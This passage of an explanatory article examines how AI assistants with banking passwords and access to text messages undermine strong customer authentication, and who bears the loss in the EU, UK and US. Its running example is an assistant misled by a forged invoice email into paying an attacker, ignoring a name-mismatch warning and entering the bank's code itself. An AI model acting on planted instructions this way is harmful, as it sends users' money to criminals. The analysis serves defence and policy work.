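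Online payments have a further protection called dynamic linking. Let *a* be the amount and *p* the payee that the payer approved, and let *a*′ and *p*′ be the amount and payee in the order the bank is about to carry out. The code is valid only if

(*a*′, *p*′) = (*a*, *p*)

The bank must also make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. Dynamic linking makes a payment code less useful to a thief than the codes in the attacks on Comet and Claude in Chrome. Anyone with the Slack code could sign in to Slack, whereas a code for a €200 payment to a plumber can only approve that payment.

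Banks may skip the check for some payments. For example, a bank may skip it for an online transfer of up to €250 if the bank judges the risk low and fraud makes up no more than 0.01 percent of the value of its online transfers. An assistant in a signed-in session could then send the money without a code.

### A €200 transfer, with and without an assistant

Suppose a user owes a plumber €200, and the bank confirms transfers by text. With a person holding the phone, the payment goes like this:

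1. **Order.** The user signs in with a password and enters the plumber's name, account number and the amount.
2. **Name check.** The bank checks whether the name matches the account, as euro-area banks have had to do since October 2025.
3. **Text.** The bank sends a code together with the amount and payee.
4. **Approval.** The user sees that the details are right and types the code.
5. **Payment.** The bank confirms that the order has not changed and sends the money.

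If a criminal changes the account number after step 3, the code becomes invalid. If a criminal uses a stolen password to start a separate transfer, the resulting text names the wrong payee, which gives the user a chance to stop the transfer.

Now suppose the user asks an assistant to pay the plumber's invoice. The assistant can use the saved password and read texts, and an attacker has sent an email that imitates the invoice but gives a different account:

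1. **Order.** The assistant signs in and enters the attacker's account number.
2. **Name check.** The bank warns of a mismatch if the assistant gives the plumber's name. The assistant may ignore the warning, and there is none if the false invoice names the real holder of the attacker's account.
3. **Text.** The bank accurately reports that €200 is about to go to the attacker.
4. **Approval.** The assistant takes the code from the text and types it. The user doesn't look at the phone.
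5. **Payment.** The order has not changed since step 1, so the bank sends the money.

The attacker never handles the code, so they don't need a way to extract it. The bank follows its procedure, but only the assistant, which the attacker has already misled, reads the bank's message.

The notation for password resets shows what happened to the two elements. Let T stand for the transfer, P for the password, S for the texted code and D for control of the assistant. The bank's rule is

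T ⇐ P ∧ S

When an assistant has access to both the password and the confirmation code, a criminal who misleads it can get past both checks. Suppose a criminal has a 1 in 100 chance of stealing the password and, independently, a 1 in 100 chance of getting the code. The chance of getting both is 1 in 10,000. If the criminal also has a 1 in 100 chance of misleading the assistant, the chance of getting past both checks rises to about 1 in 100, which makes the protection about a hundred times weaker. These figures are invented, but the two checks are no longer independent, whatever the real figures are.

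| Protection | When the assistant has the password and the texts |
|---|---|
| Two independent elements | A formality, because the assistant supplies both |
| Showing the payer the amount and payee | A formality, unless the user also reads the message |
| Tying the code to the amount and payee | Survives against later changes, but not against an order that was wrong from the start |
| One use per code, few attempts | Survives |
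| Name check | Survives only if the assistant stops at a mismatch |
| The bank's fraud monitoring | Survives in part, because the device and location are familiar |
| Spending limit | Survives if the assistant cannot raise it |
| Fingerprint in place of the text | Survives if the user reads the screen before touching the sensor |

A code for setting up the bank's app on a new phone would be more valuable to an attacker than a payment code because, together with the password, it might give the attacker lasting access to the account. The EU plans to replace much of PSD2 with the Payment Services Regulation. The text in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) requires strong customer authentication and different communication channels before a new app works. It also requires a default delay of four hours and a notice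 to the customer. The same delay applies when a customer raises a spending limit remotely.

Four hours is long enough for most people to notice a message. But an assistant connected to both email and texts can read two supposedly separate channels, and could delete the notice if it were misled. The delay protects users best if the bank also calls them or notifies them on a device the assistant can't reach.

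### Who bears the loss in Europe

Liability depends on whether the payer authorised the payment. Under PSD2, the bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. The customer may have to cover up to €50 of the loss if someone stole or misused the means of payment, but nothing if the customer could not have detected the theft or misuse before the payment. A customer who was grossly negligent, meaning seriously careless, can lose the full amount.

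These rules fit reasonably well when a criminal obtains the password and codes through an assistant and then makes the payment, because the customer did not consent to it. The dispute would be about whether the customer was grossly negligent in giving the assistant that access. Banks' terms commonly forbid sharing credentials, but breaking a term is not automatically gross negligence. A court might judge a customer who used an assistant built into the phone less harshly than one who pasted a banking password into an unknown program.

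The plumber example is harder because the user's own assistant made the payment. Ashurst, a law firm, notes that PSD2 treats a payment as authorised only if the payer has consented to it. The user consented only to paying the plumber, so on that view the transfer was unauthorised. The bank could reply that it received the correct password and code from software the user had chosen to act for them.

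Pinsent Masons, another law firm, proposes asking what the user originally allowed the agent to do, such as spend up to £100, and whether each payment fell within those limits. In the plumber example, a user who said "pay the plumber" would have a good claim, because the money went to someone else. A user who had told the assistant to pay any invoice under €250 would have a weaker one. The test gives users a reason to keep their instructions narrow, but no court has to follow it.

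Addleshaw Goddard go further and argue that strong customer authentication is impossible when an agent pays without direct contact with the customer. This argument may not help the customer. PSD2 spares a payer from loss if the bank did not require the authentication, but the bank in the example did require it, and the assistant supplied the answers. The Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation* describes it as unresolved whether the bank is authenticating the consumer's identity or the agent's delegated authority.

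### What the new EU regulation would change

The Payment Services Regulation is not yet law. EU governments adopted their position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to 0, according to *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026). At the start of November, the European Parliament still had to hold its second reading before the text could be signed and published. The chair of Parliament's economic committee had said in May that she would recommend accepting the text unchanged.

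Most of the regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, which happens 20 days after publication. Clifford Chance's *Impact of PSD3* (2026) estimated in April that most of it would apply from the first half of 2028, assuming publication by early summer. If publication came at the end of December 2026, these rules would apply from October 2028.

Several provisions of the agreed text could help someone whose assistant paid a fraudster. One treats a payment as unauthorised if a third party initiated or changed it without the user's consent, including with credentials obtained by fraud. A customer could argue that the attacker was that third party and the assistant was only the tool. But the text doesn't mention AI agents, so this argument is untested.

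The bank would also have to prove that the payment was authorised, and a record of successful authentication would not necessarily be enough. PSD2 has a similar rule. Under the new text, the bank must also invite the customer to explain what happened before it refuses a claim. A log showing that the assistant had just read a false invoice could be important evidence.

Banks would have new reasons to stop suspicious payments. A bank that has objective grounds to suspect fraud but lets a payment through would bear the loss, unless the payer acted fraudulently. It would also have to refund the payer if it could not show that both banks had monitored the payment.

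The regulation would extend refunds to some payments that the customer did authorise. A consumer could recover the full amount if a criminal posing as their bank manipulated them into paying. They would have to report the fraud to the bank and the police, and would lose the claim if they had been grossly negligent. The wording covers a consumer "manipulated by a third party", but it is unclear whether that includes a consumer whose assistant read the false message without their knowledge. A false invoice from a plumber would not qualify, because the criminal did not pose as the bank.

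### Britain's scam refunds and America's rule on shared access

Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal deceives someone into sending a bank transfer. Reimbursement is limited to £85,000 per claim, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost equally. A bank may deduct up to £100 from each claim, except for vulnerable customers, and may refuse a customer who was grossly negligent. Unauthorised payments come under separate rules much like PSD2's, with a limit on the customer's liability of £35 instead of €50.

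A payment made by a misled assistant could fall outside both the rules on unauthorised payments and the rules on scams. The scam rules cover a consumer whom a criminal has manipulated, deceived or persuaded into transferring money. A bank might argue that the payment was authorised, because the consumer had authorised the assistant to pay, and that it was not a scam payment, because only the assistant was deceived. That result would be hard to justify, because the customer would be worse off than someone who had made the same mistake in person. Freshfields (2026) suggested in May that regulators might follow the treatment of push payment fraud by analogy, but found no guidance on liability for agents.

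Under US law, liability depends more on whether the customer gave someone access. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A customer who reports the loss or theft of a card, code or other "access device" within two business days is liable for at most $50. The limit rises to $500 for later reports, and a customer who takes more than 60 days to report an unauthorised transfer shown on a statement can lose more. Carelessness doesn't raise these limits, even if the customer wrote a PIN on the card.

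But a transfer is not unauthorised if the customer gave the access device to the person who made it. Under the official interpretation, this is true even when that person goes beyond what the customer allowed, for example when a relative who was told to withdraw $50 takes $200. The customer bears the whole loss until they tell the bank that the person no longer has permission.

A bank could argue that a customer who gives an assistant their password has furnished it to the company that runs the assistant. The customer would then be in the same position as someone who gave their password to a relative who misused it. The same interpretation protects a customer if a criminal obtained the access device by fraud, so a criminal who extracted a code from the assistant and used it would probably not count as someone the customer had authorised. It is unclear whether an attacker who only steers the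 assistant has "obtained" anything. Of the laws compared here, Regulation E gives the strongest reason not to share a banking password with an assistant.

The table shows what a customer might lose on a payment of 200 in the local currency. The outcomes when an assistant is misled are unsettled everywhere, while the others follow from the rules as written.

| Rules | A criminal pays with a stolen password and code | A misled assistant pays the criminal | The user is deceived and makes the payment |
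|---|---|---|---|
| EU, in force | 0 to 50, or 200 after gross negligence | Unsettled | Usually 200 |
| EU, agreed regulation | 0 to 50, or 200 after gross negligence | Unsettled | 0 if the criminal posed as the user's bank, otherwise usually 200 |
| UK | 0 to 35, or 200 after gross negligence | Unsettled | 0 to 100, or 200 after gross negligence |
| US | Up to 50 if reported within two business days, more if later | Unsettled, with a real risk of 200 | Usually 200 |

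### Could the AI company have to pay?

An AI company that starts payments from its customers' bank accounts might need a licence as a payment initiation service, a business that sends payment orders to a bank for the customer. Ashurst raises the question without settling it. A licence would make the company responsible for part of the loss.

Under the agreed EU text, the customer would still claim from the bank. The payment service would then have to show that, within its own part of the process, the payment was authorised and properly handled, and would have to compensate the bank if the service was at fault. The service would have to identify itself each time and could not change the amount or payee. It would normally have to use the bank's dedicated interface for such services, so an assistant that taps through the banking app, as Doubao did, would not fit this model.

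If there is no licence or clear contract, the user may find that nobody accepts responsibility. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026) points out that an AI provider, a payment firm, a bank and a merchant can each describe itself as a limited intermediary. The article recommends that providers keep records of the user's instruction, the permissions in force and the information the agent relied on. These records could settle many disputes, but they would also reveal a lot about the user's finances.

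### What regulators have said

The clearest official statement of 2026 is HM Treasury's *Modernising payment services regulation*, published in July. It said that Britain's payment rules predate AI and "may not fully facilitate the use of agentic AI", and asked whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability for unauthorised payments need updating. Responses were due by 6 October, according to Linklaters' *UK to future proof payment services*.

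The Treasury wants Britain to lead in agentic payments. It plans to move the strong customer authentication rules from legislation into the rulebook of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which could then change them more quickly. The FCA already lets firms test AI products in its Supercharged Sandbox, though a successful test would not decide who pays when a product fails with a real customer. The Treasury says a record number of firms applied to join the sandbox's second group.

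The EU has no special regime for AI agents, and the law firm Osborne Clarke writes that their payments remain subject to PSD2 and its technical standards. On 3 December 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* reported that European regulators had signalled that the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance could reach specialist AI companies. Those rules are meant to keep financial services running safely and don't cover customer refunds.

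Neither the EBA nor the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau appears to have issued rules on who is liable when an AI agent is misled. The EBA could soon address part of the problem in the new authentication standards it must draft within a year of the Payment Services Regulation entering into force. These standards may include exemptions based on the level of fraud risk, the amount or recurrence of a payment, and the channel used. An exemption for agents with tight spending limits could fit those criteria.

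### Signed mandates in place of shared codes

Several payment schemes let an assistant pay without the user's password or confirmation codes. The user approves a record of what the assistant may buy, called a mandate, and signs it with a key on their device. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the mandate is genuine and unaltered. The assistant cannot produce a new signature by reading the user's text messages.

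Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025. In its original version, AP2 distinguishes purchases where the user is present from those where the user is away:

- **The user is present.** The merchant signs a Cart Mandate containing the goods and the price. The user's device displays it, and the user signs that exact purchase.
- **The user is away.** The user signs an Intent Mandate in advance, such as "buy a printer for up to €200 by Friday". The agent then shops within those limits. A merchant that is unsure what the user wants can require the user to return and confirm.

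In both cases, a separate Payment Mandate shows the card network and bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present. *Trust is the new infrastructure in agentic commerce*, an article by the consultancy 11:FS, describes a similar division, with a flag in the payment message and the user's approval and limits in a separate record. Older card systems usually read only the payment message, so their operators would have to add a step to check the mandate.

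Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, addresses the separate question of how a merchant can tell a recognized agent from a malicious bot. The agent signs its web requests with a key the merchant can look up. Each signature covers the merchant's domain and the page, expires quickly and contains a number that prevents reuse. It also shows whether the agent is browsing or paying.

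Mastercard's Agent Pay, announced in April 2025, gives a registered agent a token in place of the card number. The token is tied to that agent and works only within the permissions the cardholder has given, so it is much less useful to a thief than a card number. The bank can also see that an agent made the payment.

A misled agent would still sign its requests correctly and use its own token, so the spending limits are the more important protection against planted instructions. Let *P* be the set of approved payees, *A* the maximum for one payment, *E* the expiry time and *B* the total budget. A bank or payment network that enforced all four would accept a payment of amount *a* to payee *p* at time *t* only if

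*p* ∈ *P*, *a* ≤ *A*, *t* ≤ *E* and (amount already spent) + *a* ≤ *B*

If the plumber's real account is the only payee in *P*, the false invoice fails. If the mandate allows any payee, the attacker can still take up to *B*. An assistant that has the password and can read the texts could lose up to the account's transfer limit, and perhaps raise that limit too.

The user's approval of the mandate also has to be secure. An assistant that controls the screen could press "approve" on a mandate it wrote, unless signing requires a fingerprint. A person who signs many mandates may also stop reading them, as happened with approval prompts. A single mandate for a month of groceries might get more attention than 30 separate requests.

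AP2 began with card payments, so its first version would not have replaced the €200 bank transfer. Britain is developing something similar for transfers. HM Treasury proposes requiring banks to let a licensed payment service register a mandate for a series of payments, called variable recurring payments. The agreed EU regulation contains a narrower provision for payments a merchant requests under an agreement with the customer. The customer authenticates once, when setting up the agreement, and can claim a refund if a later payment is more than they could reasonably have expected.

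Some in the industry want a single authentication to cover an agent's later payments. Open Banker suggests one check could link the agent to a verified user, so the user would not have to repeat it for each transaction. This conflicts with dynamic linking, because the user would not yet know each amount and payee. The EU could allow it through an exemption, but a mandate that specifies neither the amount nor the payee would remove most of the protection dynamic linking provides.

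### Regulators that are phasing out texted codes

Some regulators are removing texted codes because criminals can intercept them or persuade people to read them out. The change also takes codes out of the messages that AI assistants read, although regulators did not make it for that reason.

| Country | What the regulator decided | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Major retail banks stop using one-time codes for sign-in by customers who have a digital token in the banking app | Within three months of July 2024 |
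| United Arab Emirates | Banks replace codes sent by text and email | From July 2025, to finish by March 2026 |
| India | Payment firms may use other methods for the second factor, but texted codes remain legal | From 1 April 2026 |
| Philippines | Financial institutions limit codes that others can intercept, including those sent by text and email | By June 2026 |

Approval inside a banking app is safer than a texted code only if the assistant can't complete it. In the plumber example, a fingerprint check would bring the user back to a screen showing the attacker's name. If the app only required tapping "approve", the assistant could do that without the user seeing the screen.

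In the EU, by contrast, the agreed regulation requires banks to offer more than one method of authentication and generally bars them from making authentication depend on owning a smartphone. This protects older people and others who cannot or do not want to use an app, and for many of them a text is the simplest alternative. A small card reader or security key would serve the same purpose without exposing codes to an assistant, though banks would have to supply the devices and customers would have to carry them.

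### Strict rules and the assistants people use anyway

Banks have good reasons to prefer fixed rules. A rule that every transfer needs two elements and a matching payee produces the same result each time, and an auditor can later check whether the bank followed it. Using a model to judge whether a payment fits what the user probably meant is harder to audit and easier to manipulate. This argument has a limit, since in the plumber example the money would be lost even though the records were in order.

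Blocking assistants altogether, as Chinese apps did with the Doubao phone, could make matters worse if users respond by handing over their full credentials. Let *r* be the expected loss per user when assistants have a controlled route, such as a spending mandate, and *R* the loss when they have the password and codes. If a share *h* of the people who would have used the controlled route hand over their credentials instead, blocking reduces losses only when

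*h* × *R* < *r*

If full credentials are ten times as dangerous, blocking increases the overall risk once more than one in ten of these people get around it. Nobody appears to have measured *h* for AI assistants.

This concern has a precedent. Before PSD2, budgeting apps and payment services often signed in to banks with their customers' own passwords. The EU required these services to have a licence and required banks to give them access. The agreed regulation would direct nearly all of that access through dedicated interfaces. Banks could then identify the service instead of guessing whether an unusual session belonged to a customer, a company or a thief.

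The regulation would also make it harder for banks to justify indiscriminate blocking. A bank could not refuse an authorised payment that met all the conditions in the customer's contract, unless the law provided otherwise, and it could not suspect fraud solely because an order was unusual. But it would bear the loss if it ignored good reasons for suspicion. Freshfields suggest that banks use the agent's identity and the user's original instruction to tell legitimate agents from fraud. The agreed text limits fraud monitoring to listed types of data, such as device details and payment history. An agent's identity might fit one of those types, but the user's instruction fits less easily, so a bank might have to judge a payment without the best evidence of whether the user wanted it.
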